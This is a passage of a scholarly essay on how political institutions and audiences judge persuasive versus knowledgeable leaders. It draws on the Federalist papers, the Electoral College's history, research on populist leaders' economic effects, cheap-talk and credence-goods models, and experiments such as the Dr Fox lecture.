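Madison also wanted to keep legislatures small. If every Athenian had been a Socrates, he writes, "every Athenian assembly would still have been a mob" (*Federalist* no. 55). In no. 58 he adds that the larger an assembly is, the more members it will have with little information and weak abilities, and eloquence works best on them. A few speakers can therefore control a large assembly more easily than a small one. The *Gorgias* makes a similar point, that an orator is more convincing than a doctor only to people who do not know medicine.

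These two arguments imply different remedies. If the trouble is ignorant members, a city could educate them or choose them more carefully, but if even wise people become a mob in large numbers, only a smaller meeting will help. Madison gives no evidence that would distinguish between them, and the trial of the generals fits either.

### Delay

Another group of devices gives people time to change their minds. Madison argues that a senate can protect the people against their own "temporary errors and delusions", and that Athens would have escaped much anguish if it had had one (no. 63). State legislatures would choose senators for six-year terms. Hamilton gives a similar reason for a four-year presidential term (no. 71). He thinks that when the people's wishes conflict with their interests, the president should resist those wishes until the people have had time for cooler reflection.

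Delay corrects a choice that people make in a passing mood, but it does little about ignorance unless somebody uses the time to find out the facts. The Athenians spared Mytilene after a single night let their anger cool. They had five days to reconsider the Sicilian expedition but went ahead, because they knew no more about Sicily than before.

A fixed term protects a president who won by flattery as much as one who won on merit. The flatterer can use those four years to resist the voters' second thoughts as well as their first impulses. Hamilton's argument therefore depends on how well the method of election works.

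### Whom the filters favour

The Anti-Federalists, who opposed the Constitution, thought these devices would select for wealth and social position rather than wisdom. Melancton Smith made this case at the New York ratifying convention in June 1788. The new House of Representatives would have only 65 members for the whole country, so each district would be very large. Smith argued that well-known and wealthy men could easily combine across such a district, while ordinary voters would scatter their votes and hardly ever unite, except behind "some popular demagogue", who would probably have no principles.

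On this last point, Smith predicts the opposite of Madison. Both agree that an unknown man of modest means will struggle in a large district, but Smith adds that someone good at attracting crowds will not. His argument seems stronger for offices where voters learn about candidates mainly from a distance.

Smith also had a different idea of what rulers need to know. He accepted that a representative should understand commerce and politics, and that educated men were best prepared for this. But he thought that taxing people fairly also required knowing how farmers and tradesmen lived, which he believed the middling class knew better. If he was right, admitting only the educated brings in some useful knowledge but excludes some too. Ober's account of Athens, where potters and farmers served together on councils, supports Smith's view.

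The Federalists could correctly answer that voters would remain free to elect a farmer, but that does not address the objection, which is about who would win under these rules.

### Electors who stopped choosing

Hamilton's most direct answer to the problem of hidden knowledge was the Electoral College (no. 68). A small number of electors appointed by each state, rather than the people themselves, would choose the president. They would meet in their own states, away from the excitement of a single national gathering, and use their own judgement. He thought that "talents for low intrigue, and the little arts of popularity" might win a man the highest office in one state, but that winning the whole Union would take other merits.

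In the earlier example, suppose the public's impression of ten candidates correlates with their knowledge at 0.2, while the electors' judgement correlates at 0.5. On average, the public's choice would be 0.31 standard deviations more knowledgeable than the average candidate, and the electors' choice 0.77. But the public has to find such electors. Hamilton could plausibly say that people can judge a respected neighbour better than a distant candidate for president, but they also need a reason to let the neighbour decide for them.

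Most voters saw no reason for presidential electors to exercise independent judgment. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chiafalo et al. v. Washington* (2020), Justice Elena Kagan traced how quickly the electors lost their independence. By the first contested election, in 1796, would-be electors declared in advance which party's candidate they would support, and all but one voted as expected. Samuel Miles, a Federalist from Pennsylvania, voted for Thomas Jefferson because Jefferson's supporters had narrowly won the state. An angry Federalist voter wrote that he had chosen Miles "to act, not to think".

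The voting rules soon had to change to suit the parties. Each elector originally cast two votes for president, and in 1800 every elector who voted for Jefferson also voted for his running mate, Aaron Burr, so the two tied. The House of Representatives needed 36 ballots to break the tie. The Twelfth Amendment of 1804 gave electors separate votes for president and vice president, so they could vote for a party ticket without creating a tie between its candidates. By 1832 all states but one held popular elections to choose their electors. Electors have since broken their commitments some 180 times in more than 23,000 votes, but have never changed the outcome. Over a third of those cases came in 1872, after a candidate had died.

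Three electors from Washington State tried to revive the older idea that electors should use their own judgment in 2016. They had pledged to vote for Hillary Clinton but voted for Colin Powell, a former secretary of state, hoping that electors from states Donald Trump had won would also abandon their candidate and send the election to the House. Only seven electors nationwide broke their pledges. The state fined the three $1,000 each, and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the fines. By then 32 states and the District of Columbia required electors to vote for the candidate they had pledged to support, and 15 of those states punished or replaced electors who did not.

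This record shows why a filter of independent electors is hard to maintain. Voters can easily check whether an elector kept a promise but may never know whether he judged wisely, so electors who promise a particular vote have an advantage over those who offer only good judgement. The hidden-knowledge premise thus applies to electors much as it does to rulers. The record does not show that independent electors would choose badly, because they hardly ever had the chance. In the elections before 1796, George Washington was the obvious choice.

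Party leaders did some of the filtering instead by bargaining over nominations at national conventions, where a candidate had to satisfy colleagues who had worked with him. That check also weakened from 1972, when both parties began letting voters in the states choose most of the convention delegates.

### Presidents who address the people

Custom can restrain rhetoric without a written rule. The political scientist Jeffrey Tulis argues in *The Rhetorical Presidency* (1987) that nineteenth-century presidents mostly avoided speaking to the public about policy and instead sent written arguments to Congress, where members who knew the subject could answer them. Andrew Johnson broke with this custom in 1866 when he toured the country attacking his opponents. The House later made his inflammatory speeches one of its grounds for impeaching him, although the Senate never voted on that charge.

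Tulis credits Woodrow Wilson, president from 1913 to 1921, with the theory that replaced this custom. Wilson believed that a president should find out what the people wanted, put it into words and use their support to get Congress to act. Tulis says that later presidents have had to work under both the old Constitution and Wilson's theory, which conflict. He thinks Lyndon Johnson's War on Poverty suffered from this conflict because Johnson's appeals to the public hurried Congress into passing a programme it had barely examined.

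If Tulis is right, the custom reduced the rewards of eloquence, and its disappearance has made speaking ability matter more in how the country chooses presidents. Mel Laracey disputes Tulis's history in *Presidents and the People* (2002), pointing out that many early presidents appealed to the public through friendly newspapers, as Andrew Jackson did through the *Washington Globe*. That weakens the claim that early presidents kept policy arguments within the government, but writing for a newspaper takes different abilities from speaking to a crowd.

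In *On Deaf Ears* (2003), George Edwards finds that presidents' speeches seldom change public opinion, even when the president is as gifted a speaker as Ronald Reagan, who failed to win majority support for aid to the rebels in Nicaragua. If so, presidents speak more than they used to without persuading many people, and rhetoric in office is less dangerous than Tulis supposes. Edwards's finding doesn't settle whether speaking well helps a candidate win office, since voters may choose a leader for his manner and still reject his policies.

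### What populist leaders cost

In *Populist Leaders and the Economy*, Funke, Schularick and Trebesch (2023) tried to measure the economic cost of populist leaders. They class a leader as populist if he or she divides society into "the people" and "the elites" and claims to be the only true representative of the people. They searched 770 academic books, chapters and articles for the names of 1,482 leaders who governed 60 countries between 1900 and 2020, and included only the 51 clear cases.

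A populist in this sense resembles the flatterer in Plato and Aristotle, since he tells the people that they are virtuous and that others are to blame. But Funke and colleagues did not measure how persuasive leaders were or how much they knew. They count Reagan, Margaret Thatcher and Tony Blair as non-populists, although all three were effective speakers, and they count Rafael Correa of Ecuador as a populist, although he has a doctorate in economics. Their results therefore concern the harm done by leaders who make populist appeals, and only indirectly the harm done by choosing persuasive leaders over knowledgeable ones.

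Populists often come to power after an economic crisis, so a simple comparison of growth rates could blame them for troubles they inherited. Funke and colleagues therefore compared each country with a "doppelgänger", a weighted mixture of countries without populist leaders whose combined economic output had followed nearly the same path over the previous 15 years. The estimated effect is the difference in output between the country and its doppelgänger after the populist takes office. They repeated the exercise with countries and dates where no populist had come to power, and found much smaller gaps in the comparison countries.

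After 15 years, output per person was about 10 per cent lower than in the doppelgänger, a loss of roughly 0.7 percentage points of growth a year. The loss was larger under left-wing populists than right-wing ones. It took two or three years to become visible, so many voters would have had little sign of it by the next election. Asutay, Ball and Freytag (2025), in *Populist Ideology, Policy and the Real Economy*, describe a similar pattern, in which high growth and low inflation give way to low growth and high inflation. This is a milder version of the delayed harm Plato predicted. Populists stayed in power for eight years on average, twice as long as other leaders.

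The estimate has several weaknesses. It rests mainly on 28 episodes that began between 1946 and 2004, because only those had full data for 15 years on either side. Four of the 28 come from Ecuador. One of these is the presidency of Abdalá Bucaram, who lasted six months, yet the method counts any damage over the following 15 years as an effect of his taking office. Some of that damage may be his, but the governments that followed could have caused much of it.

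Chuang, Holian and colleagues (2024), in *A Comment on "Populist Leaders and the Economy"*, reproduced the original study's simpler growth regressions. When they added the years 1915–1945, the estimated loss in growth over the first five years fell from 0.97 to 0.43 percentage points a year, and the loss over 15 years fell from 0.73 to 0.53. Neither of the lower estimates was statistically distinguishable from zero. Two world wars and the Depression make those decades hard to interpret, so the lower estimates weaken the original result but do not overturn it.

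Magud, Spilimbergo and Werner (2026), in *Lessons from Populism in Latin America*, object that identifying populists from secondary literature could make the finding circular, since scholars may call a leader populist partly because his policies failed. They use an index based on leaders' speeches instead, and still find that populists in Latin America weakened institutions and followed unsustainable policies. Funke and colleagues had anticipated this concern. Their classifications matched those in a speech-based database in 86 per cent of the cases both covered, and their main result held when they used other researchers' lists.

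Magud and colleagues say they cannot claim that populist leaders caused the deterioration. They also find that populists in the most recent wave stayed in power longer because they governed when commodity prices were high. If voters credited their leaders for high oil or copper prices, they were judging by results but still judging badly, as the Athenians did when they credited Cleon with the victory at Pylos.

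The evidence on institutions matters more for constitutional design. Funke and colleagues find that courts and the press became less free under populists. Cole and Schofer (2022) found that liberal democratic institutions eroded rapidly and severely under populist leaders of both left and right between 1990 and 2017. If these leaders caused the erosion, they weakened the safeguards that should have limited the harm they could do, much as Aristotle's demagogues put decrees above the laws. In *How Populism Harms Prosperity*, Magistro and Menaldo (2025) studied populists who had a legislative majority and found lower income growth for more than a decade, followed by a gradual recovery. That would fit the view that a legislature populists don't control limits the damage, but confirming it would require a comparison with populists who faced such a legislature.

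Voters also want things other than growth. Cole and Schofer found that left-wing populists reduced income inequality, as they had promised, and that right-wing populists cut taxes and raised tariffs. But Weßel (2026) compared 86 countries from 1960 to 2019 and found little evidence that populist governments increased manufacturing as promised. Fortunato, Singh and Pecoraro (2024), in *From Rhetoric to Reality*, extended the data of Funke and colleagues and found that populist governments differed widely in their policies, so one can infer little about any particular leader from an average loss.

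Experts have not always been right, either. In *Should history change the way we think about populism?*, de Bromhead and O'Rourke argue that economists have sometimes been on the wrong side of disputes with opponents they called populist. They discuss the American Populists of the 1890s, a mainly agrarian movement that opposed the gold standard and called for a graduated income tax and the secret ballot. By their stricter definition, these Populists were not populist, since they did not claim to be the only true representatives of the people. The movement also wanted voters, not state legislatures, to elect senators, which would remove one of Madison's filters. The country made that change in 1913, and de Bromhead and O'Rourke note that people now consider it an essential part of American democracy.

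## Economic models of choosing an adviser

Constitution-makers mostly assumed that audiences were ignorant and tried to limit the damage, while economists have asked whether ignorant listeners can still learn something by considering what a speaker stands to gain. For example, a patient who knows no medicine may know that his doctor earns more from surgery than from prescribing rest. Most of the economists' models assume that listeners reason perfectly about such motives, so the results are an upper limit on what this kind of reasoning can achieve.

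### Advice from a biased expert

A claim is cheap talk if it takes no money or effort to make and nobody can check it at the time. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much a listener can learn from cheap talk when the adviser knows the facts but wants a slightly different outcome than the listener does.

Suppose an admiral knows how large a fleet his city needs, on a scale from 0 to 1, while the assembly thinks every size is equally likely. The assembly wants exactly the size the city needs, and the admiral wants 0.1 more. If the assembly believed him, he would ask for 0.6 when the city needed 0.5. The assembly would learn to subtract 0.1, he would add another 0.1 to compensate, and soon the assembly could learn nothing from his figures.

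The admiral can still tell the assembly truthfully whether the need is small or large if the line between the two is at 0.3. The assembly then builds 0.15 on hearing "small" and 0.65 on hearing "large", the averages of the two ranges. An admiral who sees a need of exactly 0.3 wants 0.4, halfway between them, so he is indifferent. Below the line he prefers the small fleet and above it the large one, so he has no reason to lie. If the line were at 0.5, the assembly would build 0.25 or 0.75. An admiral who knew that the city needed 0.45 would want 0.55, which is closer to 0.75, so he would lie and say "large".

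By the same reasoning, for any bias *b*, each range has to be 4*b* longer than the one below it, so *N* ranges fit on the scale only if 2*bN*(*N* − 1) is less than 1. A bias of 0.01 allows seven distinct messages, and a bias of 0.1 allows two. A bias of 0.25 or more allows only one, so the adviser conveys no information.

Both the assembly and the admiral are worse off because he cannot commit to telling the truth. If the harm from a wrong-sized fleet grows with the square of the error, the assembly's average loss is 0.083 with no advice and 0.031 with the two messages. If the admiral could commit to the truth, the assembly would lose nothing and his own average loss would fall from 0.041 to 0.01, so he would prefer to do so.

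The assembly could also let the admiral decide, an option Plato would have liked. He would always build 0.1 too much, for a loss of 0.01, which is a third of what the assembly loses by listening to him and deciding for itself. Letting him decide is better than deciding without advice as long as his bias is below about 0.29. So a city with a modestly biased expert may do better to obey him than to consult him. But this example assumes that the city already knows he is an expert and roughly how biased he is.

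### Candidates who all want the office

The admiral's words are informative because he wants a larger fleet when the need is larger. A candidate for office, by contrast, usually wants the office whether or not he is fit for it.

Suppose 30 per cent of candidates are competent. If saying "I am competent" won votes, every incompetent candidate would say it too, and the chance that a candidate who said it was competent would still be 30 per cent. The claim would give voters no information, although a candidate who refused to make it would look odd. This conclusion follows from the candidates' motives alone, without assuming that voters are childish or fond of flattery, as Plato's jury is.

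Cheap talk may reveal a candidate's values better than it reveals competence. Kartik and Van Weelden's *Cheap Talk in Elections* describes an equilibrium in which some candidates say they share the voters' values and others in effect admit that they don't. The admission can help a candidate because a politician whose leanings are well known, even if they are unpopular, will make decisions that others avoid. One of the paper's examples is Richard Nixon, a well-known anti-communist, going to China. It is hard to see how this could extend to competence, since voters have no reason to prefer a ruler who admits that he cannot govern.

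### When eloquence costs something

Employers face a similar problem, since every applicant claims to be talented. Michael Spence's 1973 model treated higher education as a solution. As Milgrom (1981) puts it in *Good News and Bad News*, talented workers use education to signal their talents to employers. Education can do this even if it teaches nothing useful, as long as it is harder for the untalented. A costly signal is an act that conveys information because it is harder or more expensive for the unqualified than for the qualified.

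Eloquence could work in the same way. Suppose winning office is worth 10 units of effort to every candidate, and each unit of a speech's difficulty takes 1 unit of effort for a knowledgeable speaker and 2 for an ignorant one. If voters elect only someone who can manage a speech of difficulty 6, a knowledgeable candidate needs 6 units of effort and runs, while an ignorant one would need 12 and does not run. Any standard between 5 and 10 separates the two, and voters can apply it without understanding the subject.

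If lessons halve both men's costs, the ignorant man can meet the old standard for 6 and will stand. Voters can restore the separation by doubling the standard to 12. Training that lowers everyone's costs in the same proportion therefore leads to harder speeches and a lot of wasted effort, but eloquence remains informative. Lessons that bring the ignorant man's cost down to the knowledgeable man's do more damage, because no standard can then exclude him and admit the knowledgeable man.

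The signal can also fail when an ignorant candidate values the office more than an honest expert does. If, for example, he values it at 20 because he plans to loot the treasury, only a standard above 10 will deter him, and that standard also deters the honest expert.

Plato and Isocrates seem to disagree about whether knowledge makes it easier to speak persuasively. Isocrates held that people persuade others with the same arguments they use when deliberating alone, which would make good speeches easier for those who have thought a question through. Plato thought that flattery needs no such preparation. Each is probably right about some kinds of speaking. Answering hostile questions about naval finance for an hour takes much more effort for an ignorant speaker than for an expert, but reciting a speech bought from Lysias takes about the same effort for both.

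### Advisers who want to look expert

Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *Reputational cheap talk*, show that an adviser without any bias often won't tell the truth, even when listeners judge him by later comparing what he said with what happened. The adviser in their model cares only about seeming well informed.

Suppose everyone in a city believes that an ally is 80 per cent likely to stay loyal. Half of all advisers have sources that are right nine times in ten, the other half have sources no better than a coin toss, and no adviser knows which sort he has. An adviser's source now warns of a revolt. Since sources are right 70 per cent of the time on average, the warning raises the chance of revolt from 20 to about 37 per cent. The city would want to know about such a large increase, but the ally is still more likely to stay loyal. If listeners take reports at face value, an adviser who predicts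 revolt will probably turn out wrong and look foolish, so he says that the ally is loyal. Every adviser in his position does the same, so the city hears no warnings. Since good and bad advisers all say the same thing, it also does not find out which ones are good.

An adviser is more honest when opinion is more evenly divided. If the ally is only 60 per cent likely to stay loyal, the same warning makes revolt more likely than not, and an adviser who wants to be right will pass it on. He still cannot credibly say everything he knows. In *Professional Advice*, an earlier version of the work, Ottaviani and Sørensen (1999) found that experts can convey the direction of their information but not its strength, and that listeners learn about the experts' ability slowly.

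This result weakens Goldman's case for judging advisers by their track records. Track records separate good advisers from bad ones only if the advisers sometimes disagree, and wanting a good record is one reason they agree. The problem is worst on questions that nearly everyone regards as settled, where a warning would be most valuable.

### Advisers who recommend what looks good

An expert who shares his listeners' aims may still mislead them if they can reject his advice. Che, Dessein and Kartik (2013), in *Pandering to Persuade*, study an adviser who recommends one of several projects to someone who can also choose to do nothing. The two agree about which projects are better, but the adviser gives no weight to the benefits of doing nothing. For example, a shop assistant may want a customer to have the best camera, but gains nothing if the customer doesn't buy one.

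For example, suppose a city can build walls, dredge its harbour or keep its money, an option worth 6 to it. The walls are equally likely to be worth 9 or 1, and the harbour 7 or 4. Only the adviser knows the actual values, and he gains nothing if the city keeps its money. If he always recommended the better project, the city would build the walls whenever he recommended them, because it could infer that they were worth 9. When he recommended the harbour, the city would keep its money, because it could infer only that the walls were worth 1 and the harbour 5.5 on average. The adviser therefore has a reason to recommend the walls even when they are worth only 1.

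In one equilibrium of this example, the city follows a recommendation of the harbour only a quarter of the time. When the walls are worth 1 and the harbour 4, the adviser recommends the walls half the time, and the city builds them, though both the city and the adviser would have preferred the harbour. The adviser favours the walls because a recommendation makes them look better, even though they are worth 5 on average and the harbour 5.5. Che and colleagues prove that a project with a lower expected value can have this advantage.

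Unlike Plato's flatterer, this adviser knows exactly what each project is worth and wants the city to have the best one. In the model, a good adviser may have to lie to be believed, as Diodotus complained, even among people who reason well and largely want the same thing. This depends on how much the alternative is worth. If keeping the money were worth only 3, the city would accept either recommendation and the adviser could be honest.

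### Rival advisers

The models so far give each listener only one adviser. Gentzkow and Kamenica note that political and legal thinkers have long expected competition to bring out more information, and that this belief underlies free speech, a free press and courts in which two sides argue. The best-known economic argument for this belief is in Milgrom and Roberts's *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986).

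Suppose ten documents bear on a proposed expedition, six favourable and four unfavourable, and a speaker who supports it reads out only the six. A shrewd listener who knows there are ten will guess that the other four are unfavourable, but a naive one will think the case overwhelming. If an opponent then reads out the other four, even the naive listener has all the evidence. Milgrom and Roberts conclude that when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition can reduce or eliminate the listener's need for prior knowledge and shrewdness. In other settings, the listener needs both rival speakers and sophisticated scepticism.

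This contradicts the hidden-knowledge premise more directly than anything else in the economic literature, but it depends on two assumptions. The first is that speakers can withhold information but cannot lie or forge documents. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* distinguishes models of this kind from cheap talk, in which speakers can say anything. Athenian speakers could lie, and Cleon and Diodotus both misdescribed how Mytilene had surrendered. The second assumption is that, for every possible state of affairs, some speaker wants it known. If every candidate in an election knows that the winner will have to raise taxes, they may all keep quiet about it, however much they dislike one another.

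Competition seems more likely to inform voters about candidates than about policies, because a rival nearly always wants voters to know of an opponent's failures. Rivals will expose failures that anyone can confirm, such as a lost battle or an unpaid debt. But an unverifiable accusation of incompetence is again cheap talk, because a rival would make it against a competent opponent too.

### Sellers who diagnose the problem

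In the advice models, the expert speaks and the listener acts. Most rulers do both. They tell the public what the country needs and then supply it, as a garage diagnoses a car's fault and then repairs it. In 1973 Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced the term "credence goods" for what such experts sell. A buyer can judge clothes before paying for them and wine after drinking it, but even after using a credence good, he may not know whether it was what he needed. The medicine that Plato's doctor dispenses is a standard example.

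Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, set out three ways in which the seller can cheat:

- Overtreatment: a mechanic replaces more parts than the car needs.
- Undertreatment: he does too little, and the car still doesn't work properly.
- Overcharging: he does the right repair but bills for a new filter that he never fitted.

Plato assumes in his comparison that the doctor aims at health. Dulleck and colleagues cite evidence that a doctor can have knowledge without good aims. In Japan, where doctors often sell the drugs they prescribe, the profit on each drug influences what they prescribe. A Swiss study found that an average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. Doctors' families may be healthier or more afraid of surgery, but the difference is also consistent with surgeons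 operating more readily on people who can't question them.

Theorists have proposed two main remedies. Under *liability*, the seller must supply something good enough to solve the problem, which rules out undertreatment. Under *verifiability*, the buyer can see what the seller supplied, though not whether he needed it. This rules out overcharging. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006) reviewed the theory in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* and suggested that car owners ask for the replaced parts back.

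In theory, either remedy is enough. Suppose a minor repair costs the garage 2 and a major one costs 6, and the buyer can see which one he got. A garage that charges 6 and 10 earns 4 either way, so it gains nothing by doing the wrong repair. Customers can work this out from the price list and will trust it more than a garage that earns more on one kind of repair. The political counterpart would be a leader who gains equally from every policy. Alcibiades was not such a leader, because he stood to gain from an expedition to Sicily but not from staying at home.

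### A test in the laboratory

Dulleck and colleagues tested the theory on 936 students, who traded for real money. In each of 16 rounds, a buyer was equally likely to need high or low quality and did not know which. The seller posted a price for each, and the buyer decided whether to trade. If the buyer agreed, the seller learned which quality the buyer needed, chose which to supply and charged one of the two prices. Sufficient quality was worth 10 points to the buyer, and insufficient quality was worth nothing. Supplying low quality cost the seller 2 points, and supplying high quality cost 6. Anyone who did not trade received 1.6 points. Buyers learned their earnings after each round, so they knew when they had needed high quality and received low.

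The experimenters created sixteen versions of the market by varying four conditions: liability, verifiability, whether buyers could recognise sellers from earlier rounds, which allowed reputations to form, and whether buyers could choose among four competing sellers. Seven versions matter most here. "Gains achieved" is the share of the possible profit from trade that buyers and sellers together made. "Undertreated" is the share of buyers who received low quality, among those who traded and needed high quality.

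| Version of the market | Buyers who traded | Gains achieved | Undertreated | Buyer's average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 45% | 18% | 53% | 1.00 |
| Verifiability | 50% | 16% | 60% | 1.06 |
| Liability | 82% | 84% | impossible | 2.12 |
| Liability and verifiability | 82% | 81% | impossible | 2.37 |
| Reputation only | 63% | 27% | 56% | 0.75 |
| Competition only | 73% | 13% | 73% | 1.21 |
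| Competition and reputation | 85% | 14% | 64% | 0.94 |

Liability worked almost exactly as the theory predicted, but verifiability had little effect. In the market with verifiability alone, only about 4 per cent of offers set prices that would have removed the seller's temptation to cheat. Sellers most often charged 6 for low quality and 8 for high, which splits the gains evenly if the seller is honest but earns him 4 on low quality and only 2 on high. The experimenters think many sellers cared about how their earnings compared with the buyer's, which the theory had left out. They also say that asking for one's old car parts back cannot solve the problem, although two of them had previously recommended something similar.

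The results for reputation and competition are discouraging for anyone who hopes that elections will work like a market. When buyers could recognise sellers, they traded more, but sellers undertreated them just as often, and buyers earned less than in the anonymous market. Competition lowered the average price from 7.08 to 5.35 but did not improve service. In every version without liability in the table, the average buyer earned less than the 1.6 points he could have had by staying out of the market.

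Reputation might have worked better if buyers had had more information. Buyers in the experiment could remember only their own dealings with a seller, while voters can also talk to each other and read newspapers. But the buyers always learned how much they had earned, and voters receive no comparable figure.

Sellers were also more honest than the theory predicts. Twenty-seven per cent of them supplied the right quality in all 16 rounds, whereas the theory predicts that without safeguards every seller will cheat and trade will stop. A population of rulers may likewise include many who would serve the public well without any incentive, but voters would have trouble identifying them, just as buyers could not identify honest sellers by their prices.

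### Taxi rides in Athens

Students in a laboratory may not behave like people whose jobs give them chances to cheat. *What Drives Taxi Drivers?* (Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues, 2013) studied taxi drivers in Athens, where a stranger cannot tell whether the driver has chosen the shortest route. In *Don't get taken for a ride* (2013), Balafoutas explains that five undercover passengers made 348 journeys on 16 routes. They travelled in groups of three, from the same starting point to the same destination. One passenger named the destination in Greek, another added in Greek that he did not know the city, and the third said the same in English. The English speaker was meant to seem ignorant of the fares as well as the streets, because Greece regulates taxi fares nationally and a foreigner might not know them.

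Balafoutas and colleagues (2011) described the method in a working paper after the first 174 rides. The passengers set off a minute or two apart and carried hidden satellite loggers, which recorded the route and let the researchers calculate the correct fare. Drivers had a good reason to take the long way round, because they earned about €0.37 after fuel costs for each minute of driving on a detour, compared with €0.16 for a minute stuck in traffic.

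Drivers hardly ever took the apparent locals on detours. The average detour was about twice as long for the two kinds of stranger as for the locals. About one foreigner in five paid more than the legal fare for the distance, compared with roughly one in twenty of the others. So drivers cheated passengers on what they seemed not to know, and the Greek visitors, who did not know the streets but presumably knew the fares, suffered only from the detours. Most drivers were honest with everyone. Balafoutas and colleagues found no effect of perceived income in the full sample, although drivers had seemed to cheat richer-looking passengers more in the first 174 rides.

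The taxi experiment suggests that educating an audience can help, because passengers got much better service when the driver thought they knew a little, whether or not they did. But *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information* (Moreno de Barreda, 2010) shows that an adviser's messages can become less informative when the listener in Sobel and Crawford's model has some information of his own. An adviser can exaggerate more safely if he expects the listener to partly correct him.

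### How choosing a ruler differs

Liability was the remedy that worked, but voters mostly lack it. A ruler who misjudges a war or a budget does not have to compensate citizens for their losses. Usually he loses the next election, which leaves him no worse off than if he had never stood.

A real penalty for failure could make even the decision to stand for office informative. Suppose office is worth 10, and an incompetent ruler fails 80 per cent of the time and a competent one 20 per cent. If candidates know their own competence, any fine for failure between 12.5 and 50 will deter only the incompetent ones. If results depend more on luck, and the two fail 60 and 40 per cent of the time, the fine has to be between 16.7 and 25, because a higher one would deter competent candidates too.

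Athens came closer than modern states do to holding rulers liable, since it fined Pericles and audited its officials. But liability requires someone to decide whether a ruler failed. In the laboratory this was determined automatically by the rules of the game, while at Athens the citizens decided, and in 406 BC they executed generals who had just won a battle. Dulleck and colleagues admit that strict liability is difficult even in medicine, because a court cannot observe a patient's pain and recovery depends partly on what the patient does.

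Citizens also have to share one ruler. A passenger who knows the streets of Athens gets an honest ride whatever other passengers know, but a voter who sees through a candidate still has to live under him if the majority does not. This partly protects the ignorant, because a speaker addressing the whole assembly cannot lie only to those who will believe him. But sharing a decision also creates problems that a single buyer does not have. Suppose three equal districts vote on a new harbour that will cost each of them 2 in taxes and be worth 5 to the district that gets it. Only the politician proposing it knows which district that is. At first, each district expects to lose 1/3 on average and votes no. The politician then names one district that will not get the harbour, choosing at random between the two losers. The other two now each have an even chance of getting it, expect to gain 1/2 on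 average, and outvote the third. He can do this wherever the harbour is going. He never lies and the voters reason correctly, but the city always spends 6 on a harbour worth 5.

Finally, a buyer can look elsewhere. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020) review research on credence goods, including studies of second opinions and of separating diagnosis from treatment. A patient who doubts his surgeon can pay for an examination by another doctor who will not perform the operation. But the people best placed to give voters a second opinion on a candidate are often his rivals, who want the job themselves. Most of the unprotected buyers in the experiment would also have done better to stay out of the market, an option citizens do not have.

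## Laboratory experiments on who seems competent

Economic models describe what a shrewd listener would infer, while experiments show how real listeners judge speakers. In the most useful experiments, researchers either control or test how much a speaker knows, then compare that with how competent his audience thought he was. Controlling a speaker's knowledge lets them find out whether audiences mistake ignorant speakers for knowledgeable ones, but not how often persuasive people are ignorant. To estimate the correlation *r* between knowledge and persuasiveness, they have to measure both without manipulating either.

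### An actor lectures on game theory

In 1973 Donald Naftulin, John Ware and Frank Donnelly published an experiment that resembles the case in Gorgias's boast about the public physician. *The Dr. Fox Effect* (Knight, 1977) says they wanted to know whether an impressive lecture could make experienced students feel they had learned something, even if its content was meaningless. Armstrong (1980) describes the procedure. They gave a distinguished-looking actor a fictitious biography and had him lecture as "Dr Fox" on the use of mathematical game theory in training physicians, a subject he knew nothing about. His talk was full of double talk, contradictions and irrelevant jokes. He gave it three times, speaking for an hour and taking questions for half an hour, to a total of 55 people, including psychiatrists, psychologists, social workers and educators. The audiences found the lecture clear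 and stimulating, and nobody realised that it was nonsense.

The half hour of questions is the most troubling part, because questioning should expose an ignorant speaker, as the *Phaedrus* implies. Fox got through it three times, probably because his listeners knew no more game theory than he did and had no reason to try to expose him. A rival who knew the subject might have done so.

The study has serious weaknesses. No real game theorist lectured to a similar audience, so we cannot tell whether these listeners would have rated an expert higher. The false biography also gave them a good reason to trust Fox, since Goldman recommends relying on qualifications when one cannot judge the argument. Walker points out that the researchers asked listeners whether the lecture had stimulated their thinking, but not whether they had understood it. Over 90 per cent said it had stimulated their thinking,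 but a baffling lecture can do that too. Peer and Babad repeated the study with the original film in *The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited* and concluded that their results ruled out "educational seduction", the idea that Fox had fooled people into believing they had learned something.

In a later experiment, Ware and Williams varied both the delivery and the content of lectures shown to 207 students, who rated the lectures and then took a 26-question test. Discover's *Boys and girls, please open your textbooks to page 69* reprints the abstract. When the lecturer was dull, students gave higher ratings to lectures with more content. When he was lively, they gave high ratings regardless of content. So a good performance can stop an audience from noticing omissions it might otherwise notice. But lively delivery also helped students learn, since they scored better on the test after lively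 lectures.

### The members who talk most

Anderson and Kilduff (2009), in *Why do dominant personalities attain influence in face-to-face groups?*, studied unscripted groups. According to PsyBlog, groups in the second of their two studies competed to solve maths problems on camera. Observers picked the most dominant members as the most competent, even when those members had answered wrongly, according to dvm360's *Speak up-or forever fall behind*. In an interview quoted in Management Issues' *Survival of the loudest*, Anderson said that the most dominant quarter of participants gave answers 63 per cent of the time and the least dominant quarter 36 per cent, though the two were equally competent.

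These results suggest that *r* was close to zero in these groups, at least if dominance is a fair stand-in for persuasiveness. But the observers' mistake was understandable. Over ten problems, a dominant member offers about 6.3 answers and a quiet member 3.6. If both are right 60 per cent of the time, the dominant member gives 3.8 correct answers and the quiet member 2.2. An observer who counts only correct answers will prefer the dominant member. To see that the two are equally able, the observer has to compare the share of answers each got right, which few people do while watching a conversation.

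People may simply follow whoever talks most, an idea that LSU's *Talk It Out, Babble On* (2025) calls the babble hypothesis. In the best-known test, *Testing the babble hypothesis* (2020), Neil MacLaren and colleagues had university students work on a task in small groups and name the members they saw as leaders. Those who spoke longer received more votes, even after the researchers controlled for intelligence, personality and gender. Men received about one more vote than women on average, according to the World Economic Forum's *People who speak more are more likely to be considered leaders* (2021).

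This is good evidence for the selection premise, but it doesn't show that what people say makes no difference. MacLaren told PsyPost in 2021 that speaking time might matter only because it is correlated with something else, such as posture or tone of voice, and that his team might not have found the best way to measure what people said. Intelligence also isn't the same as knowing how to do the task. And someone may talk more because the group already respects him and, as Silicon Canals notes, directs questions to him. MacLaren's team used a statistical method intended to deal with this, though no such method can account for everything that happens in a live conversation.

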